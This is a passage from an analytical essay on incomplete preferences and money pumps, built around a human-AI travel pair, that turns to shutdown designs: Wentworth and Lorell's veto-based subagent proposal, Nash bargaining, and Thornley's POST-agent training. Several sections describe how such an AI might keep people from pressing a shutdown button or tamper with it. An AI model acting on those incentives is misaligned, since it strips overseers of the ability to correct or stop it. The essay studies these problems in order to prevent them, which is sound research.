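Incomplete preferences don't cause most of these losses. A single expected utility maximizer would also pay to avoid a credible threat, and one whose tastes changed from day to day would pay for the hotel swaps. The veto makes some of these losses harder to inflict, because a bad trade must also avoid harming a second member's interests to go through.

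### The room upgrade that both want

Bossert and Suzumura (2007) study non-deteriorating choice, which requires the chosen option to be at least as good as a reference point such as the status quo. Both members of the pair meet this standard at every step, but it doesn't require them to find the best option available.

Suppose the pair holds A, and the coastal hotel keeps its better rooms for guests who transfer from its sister hotel in the city. A+ is now available only by way of B:

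| Swap | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 → 1 | 1 → 3 |
| B to A+ | 1 → 3 | 3 → 2 |
| Both swaps together | 2 → 3 | 1 → 2 |

The traveller refuses the first swap, so the pair stays at A even though both members prefer A+. Philosophers call this a single-sweetening money pump because the last option is an improved version of the first. The name is slightly misleading here because the pair pays nothing, but the pair has still followed a dominated strategy. In Petersen's terms, the pair is unexploitable but not opportunistic, because an opportunistic agent never passes up a sure gain.

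The traveller can't fix this by herself. Suppose she foresees the upgrade and accepts the city to get it. The assistant now has its favourite outcome, and proposing A+ would lower its utility from 3 to 2. If it follows the myopic veto rule, it proposes nothing and she stays in the city, so she was right to refuse.

Wentworth originally claimed that such a committee can't be exploited and doesn't throw away resources. He withdrew the second claim in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell, after the AI safety researcher Nate Soares convinced him it was wrong. In their example, John and David choose a pizza together. John's utilities for mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are 2, 3 and 1, and David's are 1, 2 and 3. These are the travel table's numbers for A, A+ and B, with John as the traveller and David as the assistant. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes moving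 from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes moving from anchovy to pepperoni.

The loss is subtler in their example than in the hotel case. Their offers arrive at random, and each is for some topping in exchange for whatever the two currently hold. After refusing anchovy, they can still accept pepperoni directly if it comes next. So whenever a run of offers leaves them with mushroom, no other responses to those offers would have brought them pepperoni. The loss appears only on average over many runs, where a suitable deal between the two could replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni. How much a real pair loses therefore depends on how its options arrive. A pair that often gets direct offers of A+ loses less than one that can reach A+ only through B.

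Some missed gains don't involve disagreement. Wentworth and Lorell imagine a market full of vegetarians who will give a sausage pizza, the favourite of both John and David, in exchange for a mushroom one. If the two hold pepperoni, they should trade down to mushroom so that they can trade up to sausage. Under the myopic veto rule both refuse the first trade, because both like mushroom less than pepperoni. A single person with complete preferences who refused every step down would miss the sausage too. Foresight would be enough to get the sausage, but it is not enough for the traveller in the hotel case, because the second step depends on the assistant.

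What the members know also matters. Petersen considers an agent that faces a single-sweetening pump without realising that B leads on to A+, and so may keep A and regret it later. He attributes the regret mainly to ignorance, since an agent with complete preferences that was indifferent between A and B could make the same mistake. A traveller who has never heard of the hotel's transfer policy is in this position. If she knows about the policy and refuses anyway, she loses something because of the rule she and the assistant follow.

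People disagree about how serious this kind of loss is. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker argues that competition weeds out systems that others can drain of resources, but that there is no equally strong pressure against path dependence. The other replies that path-dependent systems pass up free gains, which very powerful AI systems won't do. The first speaker seems right about ordinary products. Users would soon abandon a booking service that let hotels drain their accounts, but might never notice a missed room upgrade. The second speaker's point has more force when a system searches hard for improvements, or when the question is whether the pair is as good as an expected utility maximizer at getting what its members want.

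### Approving a whole route at once

The loss in the hotel case disappears if the assistant can propose both swaps as a single package. The traveller then compares A with A+ instead of A with B, and gains one unit. The assistant gains one too, so it has a reason to make the proposal. If the hotel drops its transfer policy, the assistant can propose A+ directly.

Packages remove the need for every intermediate booking to be acceptable on its own. The pair is still protected against money pumps, because the proof only requires that each approved change leave neither member worse off and at least one better off, and a package counts as one change. If the assistant finds and proposes every package that would benefit both members, the pair stops only at A+ or B. Packages don't settle disagreements. A pair that holds B still can't reach A+, because any package that ended there would leave the assistant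 worse off.

The package has to hold together, however. Suppose the second booking succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the pair in the city. The traveller's expected utility is

$$3q + 1(1-q) = 1 + 2q,$$

so she does better than A only if *q* is above one half. The assistant's is

$$2q + 3(1-q) = 3 - q.$$

This is more than the 1 the assistant gets from A, whatever *q* is, and it rises as the route becomes less reliable. The assistant therefore has no reason of its own to make sure the second booking goes through. One remedy is to cancel the first booking automatically if the second fails, so that the traveller risks nothing by approving the route.

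Long packages are also harder to check. A traveller who approves a ten-step itinerary has to trust that it will end where the assistant predicts, and if she can't tell whether it will, she risks the misjudgements described above. If she approves each booking separately, the pair misses some gains, but she only has to understand one change at a time, so each approval is easier to get right. Which effect matters more depends on how reliable the longer plans are.

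### A shutdown design built on vetoes

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), also by Wentworth and Lorell, puts vetoes inside a single AI. The AI is meant to pursue its task, shut down when people press a button, and not try to influence whether they press it. Any AIs it builds should behave the same way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on this problem earlier, had trouble getting all these properties at once, even in a toy problem where the AI acts, people press the button or don't, and the AI acts again.

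The proposed AI contains two subagents, each an expected utility maximizer. The first has a utility function *u*<sub>1</sub> for the normal task, and the second has a utility function *u*<sub>2</sub> that rewards shutting down. At each step the AI takes an action only if both agree, and otherwise takes a default action, such as doing nothing. Unlike a traveller and an assistant following the myopic veto rule, the subagents can plan ahead and make binding contracts.

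They also reason from different assumptions about the button:

$$\text{subagent 1 maximizes } E[u_1 \mid do(\text{unpressed})]$$

$$\text{subagent 2 maximizes } E[u_2 \mid do(\text{pressed})]$$

The *do* notation, from the study of causation, means that a subagent treats the button's state as fixed from outside and unaffected by anyone's actions. The first subagent plans as if the button will certainly stay unpressed, and the second as if people will certainly press it. Each therefore agrees to give the other full control in the case it considers impossible. Once the button's state is known, the subagent that was right takes control.

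The vetoes take effect before then. The first subagent might like to build a successor that pursues the task and ignores the button. The second would presumably do worse with such a successor than with the default action, so it vetoes the plan. Neither sees any point in tampering with the button, since both act as if tampering would have no effect. Wentworth and Lorell say they are least confident in this last claim.

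The default action plays the same role as O in the travel example, and choosing it is hard. It should be harmless, which suggests doing nothing. But if the shutdown subagent can't do better than inaction, it will veto every proposal and the AI will never act. The design also gives the AI no reason to keep the button working or to protect the people who might press it.

#### Can such a system invest?

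In the discussion under *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that the vetoes might block long-term investment. Suppose that, without a shutdown, the default action yields 0 at every step, while an investment yields

$$(-1,\ 10,\ 10,\ 10,\ \dots).$$

People who share the AI's goals would usually want it to invest. But the second subagent is sure the shutdown will come at the second step. It expects investing to bring −1 before the shutdown and the default to bring 0, so it vetoes the investment.

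Wentworth replied that this depends on the shutdown utility function. The −1 and the 10s measure success at the normal task, which is the first subagent's concern, and the second subagent may not care about them. The objection therefore needs an extra assumption, that the −1 from investing is also a loss for *u*<sub>2</sub>. But the reply doesn't show that investments will get through, since the second subagent may still refuse them if, for example, *u*<sub>2</sub> penalizes using resources. Settling the matter requires an explicit shutdown utility function, which the proposal doesn't specify.

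A travel pair can face a similar sequence when a deposit today secures better trips in later years. A traveller who considers only the deposit refuses to pay it, but she may approve if she can judge it together with the later trips. Judging the steps together wouldn't help Thornley's second subagent, which already looks ahead and is convinced that the later benefits won't arrive.

Thornley also objected that both subagents must be badly mistaken about the chance of a shutdown, which might distort their other beliefs. Wentworth agreed that this was a drawback. Another commenter pointed out that the AI would bet heavily that the button's state has nothing to do with whether a human presses it. Someone who knows better could take its money, even though the two subagents have fixed preferences and a veto each. Wentworth replied that some inefficiency may be worth tolerating for an AI that accepts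 correction. He suggested adding a third subagent with accurate beliefs that cares only about winning bets, but didn't know whether this would bring back an incentive to influence the button.

Another objection in the thread was that the subagents might agree to tamper with the button. In the example, winning a lottery would give the AI control of the button and make it much better at its task. The first subagent would want to count a win among the cases where nobody presses the button, because it raises the average there. The second would want to keep a win out of the cases where someone does, because it lowers the average there. Both would then agree to leave the button unpressed after a win. Wentworth answered that this assumes each subagent learns about the button from what happens. Under the *do* assumption, neither thinks winning could give it any control, so neither sees a reason to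 make the agreement. The design's resistance to tampering therefore depends as much on how the subagents reason about causes as on their vetoes.

#### Bargaining over the button

The proposal doesn't specify how the subagents agree on an action when both prefer several actions to the default. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem* applies a standard solution from game theory, Nash bargaining, which selects the outcome with the highest product of the two parties' utilities, measured from what each gets without an agreement. For the travel pair, starting from O, the products are 2 for A, 3 for B and 6 for A+, so it selects A+. Tripling the assistant's numbers triples all three products, so the choice stays the same.

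The post applies this to an AI with a task subagent and a shutdown subagent, both with utilities between 0 and 1. If the shutdown button is pressed and the AI disobeys, the shutdown subagent gets 0, so the product of the two utilities is 0 however well the task is going. As long as the task subagent gets more than 0 from shutting down, the AI shuts down when told to.

But the AI still has a reason to influence the button. Let *V*<sub>p</sub> be the product it can expect if people press the button and *V*<sub>u</sub> the product if they don't. If its first action leads to a press with probability *P*, its expected value is

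$$P\,V_p + (1-P)\,V_u.$$

Suppose *V*<sub>p</sub> is 0.2, *V*<sub>u</sub> is 0.6 and *P* is one half, so the expected value is 0.4. An action that lowers both values by 0.05 but cuts the chance of a press to one tenth raises the expected value to 0.51, so the AI will sacrifice some performance to keep people from pressing the button. If *V*<sub>p</sub> were the larger value, the AI might instead try to get the button pressed. It has no incentive either way only if the two values are equal. That would be a coincidence unless designers adjusted the utilities to make them equal, and that approach has its own problems.

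The post leaves out Wentworth and Lorell's assumption that each subagent treats the button as fixed, so it doesn't claim to refute them. It also suggests that a bargaining method other than Nash bargaining might do better. Under Nash bargaining, the combined AI can be represented as a single utility maximizer, and the post suggests that this may be why the AI cares about the button.

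## Can a better decision rule avoid missed gains while preferences stay incomplete?

Under the myopic veto rule, the pair can end up with A when the only way to reach A+ is through B. Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen have each proposed a decision rule that might do better without filling any gaps in the preferences. Both had single agents in mind, so it helps to start with one agent whose preferences match the pair's shared preference, including the gap between the city and either room at the coast.

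### Remembering refused options

Under Thornley's rule, an agent never chooses something it ranks below an option it earlier turned down. Suppose the agent holds A+, swaps it for B, and then gets an offer to swap B for A. The single-souring pump works only if the agent accepts. But the agent gave up A+ and ranks A below it, so it refuses and keeps B. Since it has no preference between A+ and B, it is no worse off by its own ranking.

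Thornley argues that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which offers it will get, and that it can work out what it would choose later. Suppose the agent turns down X in order to choose between Y and Z. With foresight, it would do this only if it didn't rank both of them below X. If it ranks Y below X, the rule requires it to take Z. This goes against its preferences only if it ranks Z below Y. But then, by transitivity, it also ranks Z below X, so it would not have turned X down.

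This argument fails when preferences are circular, as the job candidate's case shows. Suppose she follows the rule in the version where the dean asks for payment first. She declines to pay $20, then declines the associate post. When the dean offers the assistant post, the rule forbids her to take it, because she ranks it below the associate post. She keeps the full professorship and her money, but only by refusing a post she prefers to it.

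Thornley uses the rule to argue against the first premise of the coherence argument, that any agent who doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy. He also argues that none of the theorems people cite for this premise establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives conditions under which an agent maximizes expected utility, but it isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that someone with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they don't constrain preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy avoids domination if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that are above zero for every possibility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

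One critic replied with his own theorem that if an agent can name a price for every swap and nobody can money-pump it, its preferences must be transitive. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it is far from showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. An agent that can price every swap also already has complete preferences, so the theorem can't show that agents with incomplete preferences must complete them.

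### A pump that compels the agent to pay

The single-souring pump works only if the agent happens to choose badly. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a stronger one, which is meant to compel any agent with gaps to pay. In a travel version, the agent holds A+ and knows that a company will make four offers in order, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one:

1. Pay $20 and keep A+.
2. Pay $40 and keep A+.
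3. Swap A+ for B.
4. Swap A+ for B and pay $20.

The fees are too small to close the gap between the coast and the city. If the agent refuses all four offers, it keeps A+ for free.

The agent reasons backwards and takes precautions, which means it won't risk a worse result when the risk can't bring a better one. At offer 4 it might accept or refuse, because it has a gap between A+ and B less $20. Refusing offer 3 might therefore leave it with B less $20, which is worse than B, and can't get it anything it ranks above B. So it would accept offer 3. That makes offer 2 a choice between A+ less $40 and B, and again it might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 1 might therefore leave it with A+ less $40, and can't get it anything it ranks above A+ less $20. So it accepts offer 1 and pays the $20.

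Gustafsson defends this kind of precaution with the premise that only the options still available matter to a choice. Someone who trades A+ for B and then B for A has made a mistake. On this premise, the second trade can't be the mistake, because A+ is already gone and she has no preference between B and A, so the mistake must be the first trade. Gustafsson adds that what she does later can't change whether an earlier choice was rational, so the first trade is a mistake even if she then keeps B.

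Thornley rejects the premise that only the options ahead matter. His rule has the agent also consider the options it has already turned down. At offer 2 it won't take A+ less $40, because it turned down A+ less $20. At offer 4 it won't take B less $20, because it turned down B. Refusing offer 1 can therefore lead only to A+ or B. The agent ranks neither below A+ less $20, so it doesn't have to pay.

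Gustafsson considers a similar policy, sticking to a plan unless you prefer to abandon it. He grants that his pump would fail if rationality required this policy, but he doesn't see why rationality would require it, because by offer 4 the agent can no longer have B, and the fact that it once could is a sunk cost. He may be right about rationality, but the coherence argument is about what capable AI systems will do, and a system can keep a record of refused offers whether or not rationality requires it. Doing so also saves it money. Thornley shows that such a system is possible, but not that training will produce one.

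The dispute also affects transitivity, independence and continuity, because *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes complete preferences in its arguments for all three. The book's argument for Suzumura consistency, which rules out preference cycles containing a strict preference, does not assume completeness, and Petersen's results start from that condition.

### Choosing among whole plans

Thornley's rule looks only backwards, so it doesn't secure the room upgrade. An agent that holds A and gets an offer of B hasn't yet turned anything down, and the rule lets it keep A even if B would have led on to A+. Petersen's rule, which he calls Dynamic Strong Maximality, looks ahead as well. The agent compares whole plans instead of single swaps. It may follow a plan if no other plan still open to it leads to something it ranks higher, and if no plan it could have followed earlier would have done so either.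 (Strong maximality also handles ties, which don't arise in the travel example.)

| Agent holds | Plan | Result | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | keep A | A | no, A+ is better |
| A | swap for B and stop | B | yes |
| A | swap for B, then for A+ | A+ | yes |
| A+ | keep A+ | A+ | yes |
| A+ | swap for B and stop | B | yes |
| A+ | swap for B, then for A | A | no, A+ is better |

Once the agent has moved, the backward-looking condition works like Thornley's rule: after swapping A+ for B, the agent won't take A.

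*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that an agent following this rule is opportunistic in a wide range of cases. When the agent knows every offer in advance, its preferences need only be Suzumura consistent for this to hold. As the agent follows an acceptable plan, that plan stays acceptable, and the agent never comes to accept a plan it would have rejected at the start. It can reach exactly those outcomes that were undominated at the start.

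Petersen proves the same kind of consistency for cases with chance events, under further assumptions. The agent must have definite probabilities and stable preferences, and it must value a plan by weighting what the plan would bring in each contingency. The probability of an event also can't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. A hotel that offers upgrades only to guests it expects to accept them would violate this assumption. Petersen can drop the assumption for agents that reason backwards from their final choices. Even under certainty, those agents need the backward-looking condition as well as strong maximality. These results don't protect an agent from bad luck or false beliefs about the odds.

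### Does the rule fill the gaps anyway?

An agent with incomplete preferences might behave as if they were complete. Petersen calls this "trammelling", and it can happen when an agent gets an offer it had never considered. Suppose the agent chooses B over A+, which it prefers to A, and a company then unexpectedly offers A in exchange for B. Because the agent turned down A+, it will always refuse A. An observer will see it choose B every time, even though it has no preference between A and B.

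*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* shows that this effect is limited when surprises don't involve chance events. A surprise that only opens new routes to outcomes the agent was already aware of closes no gaps. If a surprise brings new outcomes and preferences are transitive, the agent can still choose either of two unranked options as long as it ranks nothing above either one. In the travel example, those options are A+ and B.

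Petersen also proves a stronger result for agents whose options fall into classes, where the agent can rank any two options in the same class but none from different classes. The choice then stays open between at least as many options as there are classes, however many surprises the agent meets. The travel options don't divide up this way, because O ranks below both A and B, which can't be ranked against each other. Without O there would be two classes, the coast and the city. Only the weaker result holds for the travel options and for most pairs of members with mutual vetoes, because when two members disagree about two options, there is usually a third that both like less.

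In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, John Wentworth objected that trammelling happens even without surprises. At the start the agent somehow picks one of the acceptable plans, and from then on it acts as though it had complete preferences that fit that plan. On his view, Petersen has moved all of the trammelling to the first moment rather than preventing it. This matters for shutdown because an AI that happened to pick a plan in which nobody presses the button might then stop people from pressing it.

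Petersen answers that we can't tell from an agent's choice what else it would have been willing to choose. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict what it will get, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water. The options that were permissible at first matter because they show which outcomes the agent doesn't mind exchanging, and therefore which ones it has no reason to make more likely. He agrees with Wentworth that this alone doesn't make an AI safe to shut down, and says that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions for that purpose.

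Another participant used the room upgrade to support Wentworth's point. An agent that holds A can get A+ only by passing through B, so it misses a gain if it stays at A. If the coast stands for "button unpressed" and the city for "button pressed", an agent that never misses a gain will sometimes act to change the state of the button. Petersen replied that his rule lets the agent finish with either B or A+, so it has no reason to favour one over the other. He is right about the final outcomes, but the rule still forbids the agent to stay at A.

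Another objection is that gaps achieve nothing, because for any capable agent with gaps, one can easily build an equally capable agent without them. Suppose the agent with gaps chooses B. An agent that ranks the outcomes B, A+, A, O, from best to worst, would make the same choice without needing to remember what it refused. This works for any undominated outcome, since some completion of the preferences ranks that outcome first.

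This objection is correct for a single run with known offers, because an observer couldn't tell the two agents apart. But it doesn't establish the coherence argument's claim, which is that capable systems will be expected utility maximizers, not that expected utility maximizers could replace them. The substitute ranking also doesn't reliably predict what the agent will do next time, when it might choose A+. Treating A+ and B as tied doesn't fix this. If B+ is the city with a better view, an agent for which A+ and B were tied would always choose B+ over A+, whereas an agent with a gap between A+ and B might choose either.

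So Petersen is right if the task is to predict an agent before it starts, or across many fresh starts, while Wentworth is right if we care about one long run after the agent has committed itself. An assistant that works for years and remembers every refusal is closer to Wentworth's case.

### Agents trained to have gaps

Thornley became interested in gaps because of the shutdown problem. An agent with complete preferences will rarely be neutral about when people shut it down. If it is indifferent between a short run and a long one, a small improvement to either makes it prefer that one, which gives it a reason to cause or prevent the shutdown. If it has a gap between the two runs instead, it can still lack a preference after the improvement.

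In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) therefore proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters until it shuts down. Such an agent might prefer earning more money to earning less over ten steps, but it has a gap between any ten-step trajectory and any twenty-step one. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It therefore won't give up anything to make a longer run more likely.

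This partly answers Wentworth. The agent does behave like a maximizer, but it leaves the timing of its own shutdown out of its calculations. Trammelling would be dangerous only if it filled the gaps in the agent's preferences between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley expects the agent to keep those gaps and avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* argues for such training because preferences between runs of the same length can make an agent useful, while gaps between runs of different lengths will plausibly stop it from spending resources to resist shutdown. In this work, an agent with a gap between two options chooses between them at random. The training reduces the reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length and hides the agent's earlier choices from it, so the agent does best by randomizing. The travel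 pair instead keeps its current booking at a gap, so success with these agents is only indirect evidence about pairs with vetoes.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the method leads agents to miss large gains. He discusses experiments by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button makes the run longer. The agents scored close to the maximum on both neutrality and usefulness. But neutrality is highest when every run length is equally likely, and the usefulness score compares an agent's coins only with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. Suppose a short run allows one coin and a long run allows 99. A perfectly neutral agent collects 50 on average and still gets the maximum usefulness score, while an ordinary agent presses the button and collects 99. This gap grows without limit as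 the number of coins available in the long run increases.

The neutral agent misses coins that its designers wanted, but it misses nothing by its own ranking, because it has a preferential gap between the two lengths. Petersen's guarantee would not have helped the designers, because it also measures gains by the agent's preferences.

Thorstad also doubts that designers need to accept this drawback. In arguing that the problem is hard, Thornley assumes that an agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button. An agent with some respect for human wishes might care about the interference, especially after a person has asked it to shut down. It could also take the request as evidence that carrying on would be dangerous. This is a reasonable reply for AIs that already have such respect, but Thornley intends his proposal as a backup for AIs that might not.

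Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, take another approach to shutdown, giving the instruction absolute priority so that no amount of success at a task can outweigh disobeying it. This gives up continuity instead of completeness, so the AI's preferences needn't contain any gaps for an agent to fill. They also drop completeness, but for a different reason. A person who has to choose between options she can't compare may choose differently each time, and an AI that learns from her choices will then take her for irrational.

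### What the rule would ask of a pair

Thornley's rule adds very little for a human and an AI with mutual vetoes, because the myopic veto rule already has the same effect. Suppose the pair holds *h*, refuses *x* and later accepts *y*. Accepted swaps never leave either member worse off, so both find *y* at least as good as *h*. If the pair ranked *y* below *x*, both members would also find *x* at least as good as *h*, and neither would have had a reason to refuse it. The pair therefore never accepts something it ranks below an offer it refused, even if neither member remembers the refusal.

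To get the room upgrade, the pair needs a joint plan and something like Petersen's rule. But his rule allows an agent that holds A to swap it for B and stop there. That is no loss for a single agent with a gap between A and B, but the traveller drops from 2 to 1, so she has good reason to reject the rule in this form. She could accept a stricter version that considers only plans whose result is at least as good for both members as the status quo. If the pair holds A, this leaves only the plan that ends with A+, the package of two swaps she would approve anyway.

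Someone must then carry out the plan. Thornley showed that a single agent following his rule never has to act against its preferences, but this result doesn't extend to the individual members of the pair. Once the pair holds B, it has a preferential gap between keeping B and moving on to A+, so finishing the plan violates no preference of the pair. But the assistant prefers to keep B, and *Money-Pump Arguments* treats choosing against one's own preference at the moment of choice as irrational.

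Offering both swaps as a package would remove this choice, and a contract might too. Gustafsson doesn't accept self-binding as a defence of an agent's preferences, because the power to bind oneself is an option that the original problem didn't include. This objection doesn't apply to a designer, whose job includes adding such options.

A pair that makes plans also needs a shared memory, because it no longer judges each swap only against its current booking. If the assistant starts each session without a record, or the traveller's partner takes over the approvals, the pair may not know what it gave up to reach that booking. If only the assistant keeps the record, the traveller has to trust its account of what she once refused.

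A perfect memory of past refusals can also rule out every available option. Suppose the pair holds A+ and has turned down B. The hotel then cancels the booking, leaving only no trip or B with a $20 fee. The pair ranks both below B, so Thornley's rule, taken literally, forbids both. His argument doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the agent knows all its offers in advance. The sensible choice is to pay the fee and go to the city, so a working system would have to clear its record of refusals whenever an outside event makes the status quo worse.

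## Would the human and the AI make deals that turn them into a single maximizer?

An assistant that already has the city booked gains nothing by moving on to A+. Before anything is booked, though, it might promise to move on if the traveller promised something in return. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell follow Soares in arguing that committee members have a reason to keep making such promises until the committee's preferences have no gaps that matter. If they are right, a capable human and AI that started with incomplete preferences would bargain their way to acting as one expected utility maximizer.

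### The argument from contracts

The argument begins with a pattern that Wentworth and Lorell call strong incompleteness, in which an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. The travel pair fits this pattern because it prefers A+ to A and can't rank B against either.

The traveller can promise not to veto a swap from A to B, and in return the assistant can promise not to block a swap from B to A+. In each swap, the member who made the promise loses one unit and the other member gains two. With both promises in force, the pair has a complete ranking: A+, B, A, O.

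If both swaps are sure to come up in that order, this contract has the same result as approving the route as a package. The contract can achieve more than package approval when nobody knows which offers will come. Suppose the pair's first booking is equally likely to be A or B, and the pair then gets at most one chance to swap. If they have A, they are offered B with probability 0.3. If they have B, they are offered A+ with probability 0.9. Without a contract, one member refuses each of these swaps.

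| Contract | Ends at A | Ends at B | Ends at A+ | Human expects | AI expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.5 | 2 |
| Both promises always hold | 35% | 20% | 45% | 2.25 | 1.85 |
| The AI's promise holds one time in three | 35% | 50% | 15% | 1.65 | 2.15 |

The assistant would reject the contract in the second row, because it would give up the city far more often than it got the city in return. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw, made as soon as the two sign, that settles whether each promise will bind. The draw's probabilities are chosen so that the middle option, here B, comes up exactly as often as before. The only change is that some probability moves from A to A+, which both members want.

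Suitable probabilities always exist if both kinds of offer can occur. When both promises are certain to bind, B falls from 50% to 20%. If the assistant's promise never binds, B rises to 65%. As the probability that the assistant's promise binds falls from one to zero, B's share passes through every value between 20% and 65%, including 50%. If B had become too common, the traveller and the assistant would lower the probability that the traveller's promise binds instead.

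Keeping B's share fixed is sufficient for a deal but not necessary. In this example, both members gain if the assistant's promise binds with a probability between one sixth and two thirds. The traveller prefers the top of that range and the assistant prefers the bottom, so they still have to bargain over the probability.

Bargaining can stop only when no strong incompleteness remains, because any that remains leaves room for a contract that would make the members better off. Wentworth and Lorell show that preferences without strong incompleteness amount to a utility function. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and can't rank Z against Y. It must be able to rank Z against X, since otherwise its preferences would be strongly incomplete. It must also prefer X to Z, because if it preferred Z to X, it would prefer Z to Y too. So Z has the same place in the ranking as Y. Repeating this reasoning sorts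 the options into levels, where every option on a higher level is preferred to every option on a lower one, and an option's level number can serve as its utility.

Two options on the same level may still be unranked rather than tied. Wentworth and Lorell don't see this as a problem, because an agent that is indifferent between two options will also refuse to swap them if swapping would leave it even slightly worse off. They conclude that a system that avoids dominated strategies is a utility maximizer.

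### What a completed ranking looks like

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi describes what the pair would maximize. Suppose both members maximize expected utility, the pair does too, and all three use the same probabilities. If the pair also prefers whatever both members prefer, its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. Apart from the choice of zero and unit, it is

$$U(x) = w\,u_H(x) + (1-w)\,u_{AI}(x),$$

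where *w* is the weight on the human's utility and lies between 0 and 1. For the travel options this gives 1 + *w* for A, 2 + *w* for A+ and 3 − 2*w* for B. B beats A+ when *w* is below one third, and it beats A when *w* is below two thirds.

| Weight on the human | Order | A pair that holds A and judges each swap separately |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | B, A+, A | swaps to B and stays there |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | A+, B, A | swaps to B, then to A+ |
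| Above 2/3 | A+, A, B | refuses B and stays at A |

Only the middle range of weights takes the pair from A through B to A+, and it gives the same ranking that the two promises produced. With a high weight on the human, the pair has a complete ranking with A+ on top but misses the upgrade because it refuses the step down from A to B. A maximizer that looked ahead would reach A+ with any weight above one third. A pair that judges one swap at a time therefore gets the upgrade only if its preferences are completed in the right way.

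*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) derives the weighted sum without assuming that the pair is a maximizer. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. Two policies can be mixed by choosing between them at random, so the achievable combinations of expected utility form a convex region. Every Pareto-optimal policy lies on the region's outer edge and therefore maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. For the travel options, this edge is a straight line from B, at (1, 3), to A+, at (3, 2), and A lies inside it. At a weight of exactly one third, B, A+ and every lottery between them tie.

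The two utilities have no common unit, so giving each member a weight of one half doesn't meaningfully treat them equally. Tripling the assistant's utilities would move the thresholds from 1/3 and 2/3 to 3/5 and 6/7.

A contract about two named swaps also leaves the weight largely undetermined. Suppose the pair holds B and can exchange it for a gamble that yields A+ with probability *r* and A otherwise. The gamble is worth 1 + *w* + *r*, so the pair takes it only if *r* is above 2 − 3*w*. That means *r* must be above 80% if the weight is 0.4 but only above 20% if it is 0.6, although both weights put the three options in the same order. To act as a single maximizer under uncertainty, the traveller and the assistant would have to agree on one weight to use for every such gamble. *Why Not Subagents?* treats this as a bargaining problem and doesn't solve it. The assistant's control over what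 it proposes may give it an advantage in the bargaining.

### Would they sign the contract?

The members in this argument are inconsistent, because they sign a contract entirely for the sake of later trades but, while trading, never accept a worse position in the hope of a better one later. Wentworth and Lorell admit this and reply that it fits some real systems, such as one whose designer or training shapes its preferences in advance and leaves it to trade shortsightedly afterwards. A travel company could do this by building both promises into its software. The company would then be the one looking ahead, and the traveller and the assistant might never have bargained.

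If the members do look ahead while trading, the value of a booking depends on what it might lead to. The city is worth more to the traveller a month before the trip, when an upgrade to A+ may still come, than on the last evening. News also changes its value, for instance if she learns that the hotel has sold its better rooms. So a ranking fixed at the start will be wrong later. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the members instead commit to a policy, which is a rule for what to do after each possible course of events. This seems right, but it makes the contract much longer than two promises.

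The traveller and the assistant can also get the hotel's upgrade without filling the gap between B and A+, so the upgrade alone gives them no reason to fill it. Wentworth and Lorell's inference works only for an agent that stays where it is whenever it faces a gap, and Petersen's rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* lets a single agent reach A+ with its gaps intact. The traveller and the assistant need only approve the route as a package, which commits them to nothing in cases where they start at B.

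They have a reason to fill it only if they expect to be in different situations at different times, so that the assistant can accept a loss in one in return for a gain in another. Like insurance, the contract has to be signed before the event. Once the pair holds B and expects no further trips, the assistant has nothing to gain by signing. If the traveller can be certain that nobody will ever offer to exchange A for B, her promise is worthless, so the assistant again has no reason to offer anything in return.

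Some readers of the post disputed the randomization. In the example above, the assistant's promise fails to bind two times in three, and then the pair still can't rank B against A+. One commenter argued that a pair offered B and then A+ would complete the route only a third of the time, so it would often miss a sure gain. The objection matters little when these are the only options. The traveller's promise always binds, so the pair leaves A and ends at B or A+, and the shared preference ranks neither below the other. The outcome may well disappoint the traveller, but not the assistant.

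The objection is stronger if the city also comes with a better view, B+. Whenever the assistant's promise doesn't bind, the pair can't rank A+ against either B or B+, so strong incompleteness remains. But the argument requires only that some further contract would help wherever strong incompleteness remains, not that a single contract would remove all of it. Lorell and Wentworth prove that an improvement exists, but they don't give the members a procedure for finding it or show that they would keep making contracts until they reached the final ranking.

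Bargaining also has drawbacks. If working out the terms takes the traveller an evening that she values more than the upgrade, she is better off without the contract. Someone who hates leaving a holiday to a random draw could also prefer keeping her incomplete preferences to signing any contract that would complete them. A sensible pair may therefore leave some gaps where the gains from a deal are small, so the argument predicts complete preferences only where the gains outweigh the time and trouble of arranging them.

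### Would the promises hold?

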